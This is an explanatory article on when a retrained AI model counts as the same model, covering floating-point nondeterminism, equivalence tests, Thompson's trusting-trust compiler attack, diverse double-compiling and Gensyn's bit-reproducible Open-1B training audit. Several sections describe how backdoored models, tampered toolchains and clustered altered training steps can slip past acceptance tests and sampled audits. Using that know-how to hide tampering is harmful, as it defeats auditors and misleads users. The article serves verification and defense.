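# When a Rebuilt AI Model Counts as the Same Model: Bitwise, Functional and Behavioral Criteria

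## What can match when a model is rebuilt

Today's AI models are neural networks. A neural network consists of a fixed pattern of arithmetic, which developers choose, and a long list of numbers used in it, called weights, which a computer finds by training on data. Rebuilding a model means training it again from its recorded data, code and settings to reproduce the model from an earlier run. Researchers do this to check published results, engineers to track down bugs, and auditors to confirm that a released model came from the data and code its developer named.

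Training a model a second time rarely gives the same weights, even if nobody has made a mistake, so whoever compares the two models has to decide what else should match. It could be the weights to within some tolerance, the course of training, the test scores, or the answers to particular questions. The choice matters most when the training software is faulty or has been tampered with, because a criterion loose enough to allow ordinary differences between runs may also allow the changes that software causes in the model.

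### From data, code and a seed to weights

Training begins with random weights. The program feeds the model a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions miss the right answers. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and moves each weight a small step the other way. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write one step of this method, stochastic gradient descent, as

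θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η / |B|) · Σ ∇H(y, f(x))

θₜ is the set of all the weights after t steps. The sum runs over the |B| examples in the batch, ∇H is the gradient of the loss on one example with input x and right answer y, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Large runs repeat this tens of thousands of times or more. The loss curve plots the loss over those steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's internal state at one point in training.

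Training uses randomness to set the starting weights and the order of the examples. A generator produces both from one number, the random seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence of random-looking choices. In principle, then, the data, code and seed together determine the final weights.

The result also depends on the toolchain, meaning the software and hardware that turn the recipe into a finished model. The training code calls libraries for standard operations such as matrix multiplication. Compilers translate both into machine instructions, and drivers pass these to the chips that do the arithmetic, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). According to AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chipmaker's training software, changing the number of GPUs, the division of work among them or the library versions can change the numbers even when everything else stays fixed.

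### Why honest runs differ in their bits

Computers usually store weights and intermediate results as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed count of leading digits and an exponent, as scientific notation does. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Between 67,108,864 (2²⁶) and twice that value, this leaves neighboring representable numbers 8 apart. The number 100,000,000 is one of them and 100,000,001 is not, so a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 rounds the result back to 100,000,000. Hence:

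(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The same three numbers give two answers, depending on which operation comes first. In mathematical terms, floating-point addition is not associative.

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of long sums of products. A GPU splits each sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the partial totals. It adds eight numbers as (a + b + c + d) + (e + f + g + h) if it uses two pieces, and as (a + b) + (c + d) + (e + f) + (g + h) if it uses four. Rounding then happens at different points, so the last bits of the total may differ.

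Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, trace such changes of order to several parts of the toolchain. The number of GPUs and the way the model is divided among them affect where sums are split. Autotuning software chooses among kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation on the GPU, partly by timing them, and different kernels add in different orders. Some kernels use atomic addition, in which each piece adds its partial total to a shared memory cell when it finishes, so the order can change between two runs on the same machine. Chips from different vendors also round intermediate results differently, so even adding in the same order does not give identical bits. None of this violates IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, which does not prescribe the order of partial sums, as *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* points out.

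Much GPU arithmetic is deterministic in NVIDIA's sense, meaning that multiple runs on the same input produce the same bits, as long as the machine and software stay the same. In experiments on running finished models, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found run-to-run randomness only in atomic additions, and only in a few specialized kernels. Training is more prone to this randomness because atomic additions are common in the gradient computation for attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to each other. AMD tested a configuration of the DeepSeek-V4 model and found two such parts of the gradient code that gave different bits from run to run and were not controlled by its general determinism switches.

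Cross-hardware reproducibility means getting the same bits on different kinds of machine. It is a stronger property than determinism, and even changing the number of identical chips can change the result of a deterministic run. Rhyner and colleagues got the same bits when they repeated the training of an 8-billion-parameter language model on two GPUs, but when they used four GPUs and kept everything else identical, the loss drifted away from the earlier run.

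Training amplifies even a discrepancy in the seventh digit. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) held every source of randomness fixed and changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. The finished models varied about as much as they did under any other source of randomness, and the change in the final loss was about 18 million times the change in the starting weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that slightly changing a single weight early in otherwise deterministic training reliably led two copies of a network to different solutions, while the same change later in training did not.

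In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a billion-weight language model for 100 steps with the same seed, code and settings, from starting weights identical to the last bit. The weights differed by 2.5 millionths of their overall size after one step, and by about 2 percent after 100. *Forking* (2026) reports a similarly early difference between reruns with the same seed, of about 0.00001 in loss at step 2. Chang and colleagues also rebuilt a public model in full on their own hardware, over 69,369 steps. Although the rebuild used the original's seed, its final weights were 94 percent as far from the original's as those of two runs with different seeds are from each other.

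Developers can make a rebuilt model's bits match the original's by fixing the order of every addition or by summing exactly, but both methods slow the computation. Most developers do neither, so most comparisons have to use a criterion other than matching bits.

### Six criteria

| Criterion | What must agree |
|---|---|
| Bitwise equivalence | Every stored number, bit for bit |
| Weights within a tolerance | The two lists of weights, up to a maximum distance |
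| Functional equivalence | The output for every possible input, whatever the weights |
| Matching loss curves | The loss over the course of training, up to a margin |
| Matching scores | Total results on a set of tests, up to a margin |
| Matching fine-grained behavior | Single answers or output probabilities on the inputs tested |

The last two are forms of behavioral equivalence, meaning that the models are indistinguishable on the inputs tested. The aggregate form compares total scores, and the fine-grained form compares individual answers. The table runs roughly from strict to loose, with two exceptions: fine-grained comparison is stricter than aggregate comparison, and functional equivalence does not require similar weights.

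A network with two neurons is enough to see why. Each neuron multiplies the input x by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and replaces a negative result by zero, an operation called ReLU. The output adds up the two results, each with a weight of its own:

f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) + 3 · ReLU(1 − x)

One neuron has input weight 1, bias 0 and output weight 2, and the other has −1, 1 and 3, so a computer might store the network as the list (1, 0, 2, −1, 1, 3). If the neurons trade places, the list becomes (−1, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2). Every entry has changed, and the distance between the lists is 87 percent of the length of the original one, yet f(x) is the same for every x. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! such orderings, a number with 2,568 digits. Jagielski and colleagues describe a further symmetry: multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by any positive number, divide its output weights by the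 same number, and the function stays as it was. (Rounding spoils this a little. With three or more neurons, a new ordering also changes the order of a sum, and the outputs may differ in their last bits.)

Ordinary rebuilds differ in their answers as well as their weights, although two models with distant weights could still be the same function. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained classifiers of clothing images with the same starting weights and data order, leaving GPU nondeterminism as the only source of variation. The models agreed on 93.7 percent of the test images, barely more than the 93.4 percent when no randomness was controlled. On inputs of pure noise, agreement fell to 65.7 percent.

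Functional equivalence is also hard to verify. Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing it is NP-hard even for someone who holds both sets of weights, so no known efficient method works for all networks. Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, use a relaxed definition, under which outputs may differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. They find this simple to check when δ is one in a billion, but infeasible when δ is zero. One input in a billion is negligible for most purposes, but that fraction is still large enough to include a hidden trigger.

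Loss curves and scores are averages, so two models can match on both and still give different individual answers. Two models that each get 90 percent of questions right may disagree on up to a fifth of them. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, use the established term churn for the share of differing answers, and they show that churn also misses some differences. Two of their image classifiers had similar accuracy and similar churn, but one gave more of its answers with low confidence, which was visible only when comparing the numbers behind the answers.

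A matching score is also weak evidence that the toolchain is the same. Petrov and Macdonald (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation*, tried to reproduce a model that predicts which film or product a user will choose next. With its default settings, the original code fell short of the published scores and needed up to 30 times as much training to reach them. A new implementation on a different library reached them on three of four datasets.

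Researchers who study model theft have classified similar criteria. Jagielski and colleagues study model extraction, in which an attacker tries to copy a model using only queries to it. The easiest goal on their scale is task accuracy, which requires the copy to do the task as well as the original but allows it to make different mistakes. Fidelity is harder. The attacker fixes a distribution of inputs and maximizes the probability that the copy and the original agree on an input drawn from it, including when the original is wrong. Functional equivalence requires agreement on every input. Exact extraction requires identical weights, which is impossible from queries alone because of the symmetries just described. For a rebuild, task accuracy corresponds to matching scores, and fidelity corresponds to matching fine-grained behavior. Fidelity still depends on the chosen distribution, so a rebuild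 with high fidelity on ordinary text could behave in any way on text outside that distribution.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), a book about running finished models, distinguishes three reproducibility contracts. The statistical contract requires total metrics to fall within a declared interval over repeated runs. The task-level contract allows the wording of answers to change as long as a paired test on identical items keeps the outcome within a threshold set beforehand. Bitwise replay requires identical output tokens, the word fragments a model produces. Verma presents the scheme as the book's own synthesis, and it concerns outputs rather than weights, but one of the book's measurements shows why the contract needs to be named in advance. Turning on a cache that reuses earlier computations changed the text of 34 to 47 percent of answers to school mathematics problems. The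 net score barely moved, but between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of answers went from right to wrong. The cache therefore breaks bitwise replay, but whether it meets the task-level contract depends on the threshold chosen.

### What an acceptance test needs

Any criterion looser than exact equality needs a reference and a tolerance. The reference is the model, run or set of runs that the tester compares the rebuild with, and the tolerance is the largest difference that still counts as a match. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it rejects an honest rebuild, and its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Both are needed to judge the test, because a test that accepts every rebuild has a false-alarm rate of zero but also has no power.

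The rebuild by Chang and colleagues shows that a tolerance can look sensible yet be tighter than the variation between two runs with the same setup. Before their large runs, they rebuilt a model of 150 million weights and registered a rule that the rebuild's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) had to stay within 1 percent of the original's on each of eleven held-out collections of text, at every evaluated step. The rebuild failed, with a largest gap of 4.7 percent during training and 2.0 percent at the end. They then trained a second copy part of the way with the same seed, code and settings. Over that stretch, the largest gap between their two runs ranged from 2.6 to 15.6 percent, depending on the step.

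The 1 percent rule would therefore have rejected their own honest rerun as well. It was a fallback. They had first planned to set the tolerance from the spread between two evaluations of a single checkpoint, but that spread leaves out all variation from training. They reasonably went ahead on other grounds, including exact matches in starting weights and data order. However, a tolerance wide enough to accept their reruns would have been unlikely to detect an altered tool that changed perplexity by a percent or two.

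Tolerances can also be too loose from the start. Engineers have to allow some discrepancy when they test a new kernel against a reference version that adds in a different order, and Rhyner and colleagues warn that such allowances could let many incorrect kernels through. It is better to first measure how much legitimate runs vary. Banerjee and colleagues trained 100 small networks, compared each with the average of the other 99, and set the threshold by the rate of false rejections they were willing to accept.

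Even with a good reference, it is a common mistake to train a few models with each toolchain, find no statistically significant difference on a standard test, and conclude that the toolchains are equivalent. The standard test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence. A non-significant result may therefore mean that the difference is negligible, or that there were too few runs to detect it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call confusing the two among the most widespread misreadings in science. In an audit, this mistake creates a perverse incentive, because an altered toolchain is more likely to pass when the auditor does fewer runs.

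An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the true difference Δ is at least as large as a margin δ, in either direction, and requires evidence to reject that assumption. The tester fixes δ in advance. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to reject Δ ≤ −δ and one to reject Δ ≥ δ, and the tester declares equivalence only if both succeed. At the customary 5 percent level, this amounts to checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −δ and δ.

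Suppose that models from two toolchains differ by 0.2 points on a benchmark, that the standard error of this difference is 0.6 points, and that the equivalence margin is 1 point. The difference is not statistically significant under the ordinary test, since its 95 percent interval runs from about −1.0 to 1.4 and contains zero. The 90 percent interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.2, which extends past the margin, so the equivalence test does not show a match either, and the data are inconclusive. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error. If the observed difference stayed at 0.2, the 90 percent interval would then shrink to about −0.3 to 0.7, which would establish equivalence.

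Few machine-learning comparisons have that many runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, reanalyzed a published comparison of two training methods with two runs each. The methods differed by less than 0.006 on a score between 0 and 1, within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the test did not establish equivalence. In their simulation, it had about a 3 percent chance of doing so. Reaching 80 percent power would have taken twelve runs per method, even if the methods were identical. A larger test set would not have made up for the missing runs, because it reduces the noise from the choice of test items but not the variation between seeds.

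An auditor comparing a large released model with one rebuild has a single run of each, and so can't estimate the spread between runs without data from elsewhere. The comparison also needs a margin, the largest difference that still counts as equivalent. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) bases the margin on the smallest effect worth caring about. Drug regulators use a conventional one, requiring the 90 percent interval for the ratio of two drugs' uptake to lie between 0.80 and 1.25, but there is no such convention for rebuilt models. A margin on an average score also protects only against harms that change the average.

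### Three kinds of altered toolchain

How useful a criterion is depends on what it has to detect. An accidental fault might be a library update that drops a small term from every gradient, or a chip that occasionally multiplies two numbers incorrectly. Nobody designed such a fault to escape notice, so it may well show up in the loss or the scores. But its effect may also be smaller than the variation between fault-free runs, in which case only an exact comparison or a large number of runs will find it.

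Some deliberate changes shift the model's behavior on many inputs. Someone might alter the training code so that the model favors one company's products or refuses dangerous requests slightly less often. An attacker who knows the acceptance test can keep the shift just within its tolerance. But a broad shift is easier to detect, because a tester who compares individual answers or probabilities on the affected subject can add up small differences over thousands of inputs.

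A backdoor is a deliberate change that affects a model's behavior only when the input contains a particular phrase or pattern, called the trigger. A tester who does not know the trigger will almost certainly never type it. In a construction by Jagielski and colleagues, a network layer of only 3k neurons can output zero everywhere except on a fraction p⁻ᵏ of all inputs, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. For images with 256 brightness levels, twelve neurons are enough to confine the odd behavior to one input in 4.3 billion. Comparing scores and sampled answers will almost never detect such a change. A check for bitwise equivalence would expose it, provided that honest runs agree bit for bit.

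Even then, the comparison can reveal the alteration only if one of the two runs lacks it. If the original developer and the person rebuilding the model use the same tampered compiler or library, both models carry the change and match bit for bit. No criterion in the table can detect the alteration in that case, and repeating the run with the same tools won't reveal it either.

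## Compilers: bit-for-bit builds and diverse double-compiling

The bitwise criterion comes from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into an executable, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Most users download executables that somebody else compiled, so a review of the source code protects them only if the executable came from that source. *Reproducible Builds*, by Lamb and Zacchiroli, describes an attack that exploited this gap between source and executable. The attackers injected malicious code into a SolarWinds product during the build of its executables, which led to a severe data breach at several branches of the US government. News of the attack broke in December 2020.

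### The same bytes from every builder

One defense is to build the program again and compare the results. *Definitions*, a guide from the non-profit Reproducible Builds project, defines a build as reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate every specified artifact bit for bit. Artifacts are the files people want from the build, such as executables, and usually exclude by-products such as logs. The software's authors or distributors specify the artifacts and the attributes of the environment that must match, such as the versions of other software the build depends on.

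Requiring identical bytes makes builds simple to compare. A cryptographic hash function condenses a file of any size into a short number, and in practice two different files never give the same number. Builders who have never met can therefore compare hashes, without having to agree on how much difference to allow. Reproducible Builds' *Cryptographic checksums* points out that hashes are easy to exchange even over a very slow connection. In one scheme that Lamb and Zacchiroli describe, users accept a download only if its hash matches the one that most independent builders report, so an attacker would have to take over at least half of the builders.

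Software builds also differ for innocent reasons. The most common is the date of the build, which many tools write into the executable. Others include the name of the build folder, the order in which the disk lists its files, and memory that the program never filled. Each cause has its own fix, such as recording the date of the last source change instead of the build date. To find these causes, the project builds every package of Debian, a large Linux distribution, twice under conditions that differ in more than 30 ways, including a clock set 18 months ahead. By 2021, over 95 percent of Debian's more than 30,000 packages built reproducibly.

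### A compiler that hides its own alteration

A matching rebuild is good evidence against tampering on the original builder's machine, but not against tampering in a compiler that both builders use. Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes how to tamper with a compiler without leaving a trace in any source code.

The C compiler of the Unix operating system was itself a C program, so an older copy of the compiler had to compile each new one. Thompson added two pieces of code to it. The first recognized the source code of the login program and made the compiled version accept a password of Thompson's choosing as well as the correct one. The second recognized the compiler's own source code and inserted both pieces into the compiled version. Thompson compiled this modified source once and installed the result as the official compiler. He could then delete both pieces from the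 source, because the installed compiler would insert them whenever somebody used it to compile a new copy of the compiler.

Write c(s, X) for the executable that compiler X produces from source s. The obvious check on a compiler A with published source s is to recompile it with itself and see whether

c(s, A) = A

Thompson's altered compiler passes this test, just as a clean one does. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, tried it with Thompson's original code. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the altered one 12,918. When Cox compiled the clean source with the altered compiler, the output was again 12,918 bytes long. It differed from the altered compiler in six bytes, only because the executable contained the name of its source file. After one more round of compilation, the two matched exactly.

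This is the basic example of a shared alteration, a change in a tool that both the original build and the rebuild use. Someone could detect the change from the extra 2,194 bytes only if they had a clean copy of the compiler for comparison.

A badly made alteration can still be detected. Thompson let colleagues at Bell Labs copy the compiler, and by Cox's account they noticed that it grew each time it compiled itself. A bug in that early version was adding a byte to the hidden text each time. The version that Cox ran does not have the bug.

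### Compiling twice with a second compiler

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a test that can expose Thompson's attack, building on an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998. It needs a second compiler T, of independent origin, that can compile s. In the simplest case, A's developers claim to have made it by compiling s with an earlier build of the same source. The tester then takes three steps:

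1. Compile s with T, which gives S₁ = c(s, T).
2. Compile s again, this time with S₁, which gives S₂ = c(s, S₁).
3. Compare S₂ with A, bit for bit.

S₁ and A normally have quite different bits, because different compilers generate different instructions from the same source. Wheeler's example is a C program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two compilers will almost certainly turn it into different executables, but both executables print 4. S₁ and an honest A are likewise two translations of one program. That program is a compiler, so its output is another executable, and both translations should produce the same one from the same source. Running S₁ on s should therefore produce what an honest A would produce from s, which is A itself.

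If A contains hidden code, S₂ will not contain it, since A had no part in making S₂. The outcomes are as follows:

| Test | A honest | Only A altered | A and T altered in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompile with itself: c(s, A) = A | match | match | match |
| Diverse double-compiling: c(s, c(s, T)) = A | match | mismatch | match |

Comparing S₁ with A directly would require the tester to establish that two executables with different bits are functionally equivalent. Wheeler points out that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can solve it for every pair of programs. Diverse double-compiling replaces this problem with a bitwise comparison. The tester runs S₁ on only one input, which would normally reveal little about its behavior on others, but here the output is a complete compiler, and a faithful one if T worked correctly. If A has the same bits as this output,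 it must behave the same way on every input, including the source of the login program.

Wheeler proved two results with an automated theorem prover. Under certain assumptions, a match implies that A does exactly what its source specifies, so the test detects every discrepancy between them. Under somewhat different assumptions, an honestly built A always matches, so the test never raises a false alarm.

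Diverse double-compiling assumes that the compiler described by s is deterministic and that its output does not depend on anything the programming language leaves open. The tester must also have the right source and build settings. If an older version of the compiler produced A, the tester needs that version's source too, and compiles it instead of s in the first step. Finally, T must correctly translate the source it receives in the first step. T can be slow, buggy or even malicious towards other programs, as long as this does not affect the result.

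The assumption about T is the most open to dispute. In a mailing-list exchange, Jeremiah Orians objected that the method works only for someone who already has a trusted compiler, or two compilers that don't share a compromise. Wheeler (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, replied that the dissertation explains how to obtain them. A tester can choose a compiler from an unrelated company or one much older than A, or write a simple one and keep it secret. The attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the tester might choose, and each alteration would have to affect A's source in exactly the same way. A shared alteration is therefore much less likely but still possible, so Wheeler compares passing the test to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one.

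In one demonstration, Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. Both could regenerate themselves from the correct source, and both correctly compiled a factorial program. Diverse double-compiling reproduced the correct compiler exactly but gave a mismatch for the corrupted one. A listing of the differences immediately showed code that looked for a login program.

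Two other demonstrations, on non-malicious compilers, first ended in a mismatch. Wheeler checked tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger GCC as T. Because of a defect in tcc, a copy of it compiled by tcc sometimes generated longer instructions than a copy compiled by GCC, although the instructions had the same effect. tcc also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two. Wheeler then checked GCC itself with a compiler from Intel. That mismatch arose because GCC's build procedure failed to recompile one library in the second stage, so the executable contained code from two compilers. After Wheeler worked around these problems, both tests gave exact matches. The defect in tcc was accidental, and ordinary tests of the compiled programs could easily have missed it.

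The idea also works in practice. *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) describes a check on the compiler and tools of Google's programming language Go. The check began with an early version of Go that a C compiler can build. Two C compilers, on two versions of Linux, each started a chain in which one version of Go compiled the next. All the chains produced identical bytes. Rebuilds that started from this result have since matched all 2,672 toolchains that Google published from version 1.21 up to October 2025.

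### From compilers to trained models

A trained model does not compile its own successor, so nobody can run it on its own recipe and compare the output with the model, but Wheeler's general form of diverse double-compiling does not require this. It allows a different program to produce the one being tested, and for a model that could be the training program. The tester would compile the training program's source with an independent compiler, run the result on the recorded data and seed, and compare the weights with the original's. A match would show that the original compiler had added nothing to the model.

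Diverse double-compiling is hard to apply to model training because it assumes that the output does not depend on anything the programming language leaves unspecified. A compiler mostly manipulates text and whole numbers, for which the language defines exact results. A training program leaves the order of many additions to the libraries and chips, so two correct builds of it can round differently. When they do, they are not functionally equivalent, and the second step amplifies the differences between the toolchains instead of removing them. An unaltered original would then fail the test, as an altered one would.

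Such a mismatch would also be hard to interpret. Wheeler could read the hidden login code in the list of differences, whereas rounding errors spread to nearly all the weights. Loosening the comparison is difficult too. Google signs the macOS versions of Go with a private key, so anyone checking them has to strip the signatures and make sure that doing so could not also remove a backdoor. A signature is a separate part of the file, but a tolerance on weights would have to apply to every number in the model, including any that an attacker had changed.

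Diverse double-compiling would carry over to model training if the training source code specified the order and rounding of every operation. Running the same training recipe through two independent implementations could then reveal an alteration in either one, unless both relied on the same altered library or chip.

Testers can also apply diverse double-compiling to the toolchain without involving the weights. Wheeler suggests widening "the compiler" to include libraries, the operating system and any other software whose source is available, and this could extend to compilers for neural networks. Chips are harder to test this way because testers must establish that two chips are equal. Real chips have small defects, and manufacturers often keep the final layout secret even from the designers.

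Even a perfect match shows only that the product came from its source. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a 2015 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which quietly inserted usage-tracking code into the programs it compiled. The test would not typically detect such a feature, so someone has to find it by reading the source. A model's source includes its training data, which can be far more text than any team of reviewers could read.

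## Open-1B: a training run that can be replayed bit for bit

In 2026 the company Gensyn trained a language model with software that fixes the order and rounding of every operation. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which should let anyone repeat a training step on a different kind of machine and get the same bits. The model has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens over 80,957 steps, which took 29.5 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. At every step, the software hashed the weights, the optimizer's state, the gradients and the batch of data. Gensyn published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, the hashes, and an audit program that repeats steps on a single device and checks the results.

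Gensyn's business is verifiable computing. Gensyn's *Verde* describes a market in which anyone can sell computing time, on anything from a data center to a MacBook, and buyers need a way to check the work of suppliers they don't trust. Ortega, Decker and Boneville present another Gensyn product, which lets a customer rerun a job to confirm that a supplier ran the stated model. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that bitwise verification works, although outsiders can test the released material themselves.

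### Six sources of differing bits

Most of the remedies are in RepOps, Gensyn's library of mathematical operations, which runs on CPUs and on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs. RepOps computes each sum in the same order on every chip, even when another order would be faster. For most matrix multiplications, the team also rounded the inputs to 8-bit integers (int8), and the chip adds their products as 32-bit integers. Integer addition does not round, so these sums are the same in any order.

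Chips can also compute a × b + c in two ways. A fused multiply-add rounds once, at the end, while separate instructions round the product first and then the sum. For example, in three-digit decimal arithmetic with a = 1.23, b = 4.56 and c = −5.61, the exact product is 5.6088. The separate instructions round it to 5.61 and return 0, but the fused instruction returns −0.0012. Compilers for different chips use different methods, so RepOps forbids fusion everywhere.

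Chips also differ in how they handle numbers very close to zero. In the 32-bit format, numbers smaller than about 10⁻³⁸ are subnormal, meaning the computer stores them with fewer digits and often processes them slowly. Apple's GPUs replace subnormal numbers with zero, whereas NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. RepOps sets them to zero on every chip to match the least capable one.

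A seed fixes the random choices only for a particular generator, and each chipmaker supplies its own. On a GPU, the random number that a given weight receives may also depend on how the chip divides the work. RepOps uses a counter-based generator, which computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i. It keeps no running state, so any chip can compute the number at any position and get the same value.

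Even with identical arithmetic, a replay fails if it reads the text in a different order. With conventional data loaders, the order depends on how many GPUs share the work. Open-1B's loader derives a single sequence of text windows W₀, W₁, W₂, … from the seed and the list of files. If there are R GPUs, GPU r reads every window Wₘ where m divided by R leaves remainder r, so adding GPUs changes only which GPU reads each window. Mainstream tools now offer something similar. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) presents a loader that keeps each step's batch identical for any number of GPUs.

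Finally, the GPUs have to combine their results. Each computes a gradient from its share of the batch, and the cluster averages all 48. NVIDIA's standard communication library picks the order of these additions according to the layout of the cluster. When the team summed the same numbers on one device, the result agreed with the library's to about one part in 100 billion, which is still not bit for bit. Gensyn therefore wrote its own routines. They add up the eight GPUs in each server in ascending order, and then combine the six servers as

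((g₀ + g₁) + (g₂ + g₃)) + (g₄ + g₅)

where gᵢ is the result from server i. Even taking an average needed a rule. Ordinary processors divide by the count, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by its reciprocal, which can change the last bit, so RepOps always multiplies.

### Replaying one cluster step on one device

For most of the run, each step used 1,152 windows, or about 4.7 million tokens. Each of the 48 GPUs processed 24 windows, in six groups of four. The audit program does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn:

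1. It loads the weights and optimizer state from before the step and reconstructs the step's windows from the seed.
2. It takes the windows of GPU 0, computes the gradient on each of the six groups and averages them.
3. It does the same for GPUs 1 to 7, adding each result to a running total, and multiplies the total by 1/8 to get g₀.
4. It repeats this for the other five servers and combines g₀ to g₅ in the order shown above.
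5. It multiplies the sum by 1/6, lets the optimizer update the weights, and hashes the new state for comparison with the published hash.

The program combines the servers' totals as soon as it can, to save memory. After it has processed the first four servers, for example, it needs to keep only their combined total. It can also move totals it isn't using to disk.

Eight H100s running this software processed about 42,000 tokens per second. At the same speed per GPU, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a step and almost two and a half years to replay the run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose a collective audit, in which many people each check a few steps.

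Engineering problems interrupted the run, so the team completed it in seven segments, each starting from an earlier checkpoint. The cluster therefore ran some steps twice, and the team used the hashes to confirm that the results matched. This partial test is evidence of determinism, but not of reproducibility across different hardware. Rhyner and colleagues point out that Gensyn claims the same bits for any number of devices but reports no replay on a different number. Anyone with the audit program could run such a replay.

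### How many steps to check

Suppose that the developer departed from the declared recipe in k of the N = 80,957 steps, and that an auditor replays n steps chosen at random. The probability that the auditor hits at least one altered step is

P ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

An auditor who replays 1,000 steps has about a 95 percent chance of detecting tampering if the developer altered 250 steps, but only a 1.2 percent chance if the developer altered one. The auditor has to replay the altered step itself, because all later steps start from the altered weights and follow the recipe, so their hashes match.

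An attacker may need only one step, which is enough to overwrite the weights directly or to train on undisclosed data. A typical step of Open-1B uses about 3,500 documents, and Donaghy and colleagues note that a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor. A random audit therefore works well against sustained cheating but poorly against a single substituted step. Auditors would have to replay 95 percent of the run to be 95 percent sure of catching it.

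The calculation also assumes that an auditor can start at any step. Replaying a step requires the exact weights and optimizer state from just before that step, and the released checkpoints are 100 steps apart. To check step 4,567, an auditor starts at the checkpoint for step 4,500 and replays 67 steps, unless someone else supplies the state after step 4,566. The auditor can check that state against the published hash, so they wouldn't have to trust the person who supplied it.

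An auditor who has only the checkpoints would have to replay about 35,000 steps to check 1,000 random ones, which would take one H100 about a year. The auditor can compare hashes at every replayed step, and these steps make up 43 percent of the run, so the chance of catching a single altered step also rises to 43 percent.

It is much cheaper to pick ten checkpoints at random and replay the 100 steps after each. This also covers 1,000 steps and would take one H100 about ten days, but it protects less well against changes that are close together:

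| Altered steps | 1,000 separate steps | 10 stretches of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 250, scattered at random | 95% | 95% |
| 250 in a row | 95% | 4% |

An attacker who expects auditors to work in stretches would make all the changes in one place. Gensyn could prevent this by publishing the state before every step. However, each state takes about 16 gigabytes in the formats the team used, so all of them would take 1.3 petabytes, compared with 13 terabytes for the checkpoints.

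A collective audit needs coordination as well. If volunteers picked single steps at random, they would need about 960,000 replays, on average, to cover every step, because most replays would repeat work that somebody had already done. Anyone who relies on the volunteers' reports has to trust them or have a way to settle disagreements, such as the dispute protocols in the next section.

### The cost of matching bits

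Donaghy and colleagues trained the same architecture with ordinary PyTorch, the most common software for training neural networks, and compared speeds. The PyTorch run used bf16, a 16-bit floating-point format. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed used for the model's own computation.

| Software | Tokens per second, 8 GPUs | Utilization | Tokens per second, 48 GPUs | Utilization |
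|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, bf16 | 288,000 | 40.5% | 1,136,000 | 26.6% |
| RepOps, bf16 | 23,600 | 3.3% | 129,100 | 3.0% |
| RepOps, int8 (Open-1B) | 42,100 | 5.9% | 217,500 | 5.1% |

Open-1B's software was thus 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on 8 GPUs and 5.2 times slower on 48. The gap narrowed because PyTorch lost more time to the cluster's slow network. These ratios understate the slowdown because RepOps used less precise arithmetic than PyTorch, which takes less compute. When both used bf16, RepOps was 12.2 times slower on 8 GPUs and 8.8 times slower on 48.

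Computing the hashes took another six seconds per step, or about a fifth of the time on 48 GPUs. The table excludes this extra time. The team hopes to remove nearly all of it by hashing on the GPUs instead of first copying the data to the host computer.

Using int8 to recover some speed probably made the model worse. By the end of training, the losses of Open-1B and the PyTorch version differed by about 0.2, although both were trained on the same text in the same order. For comparison, Open-1B's loss on held-out text fell by 0.12 over the last 300 billion tokens of the run.

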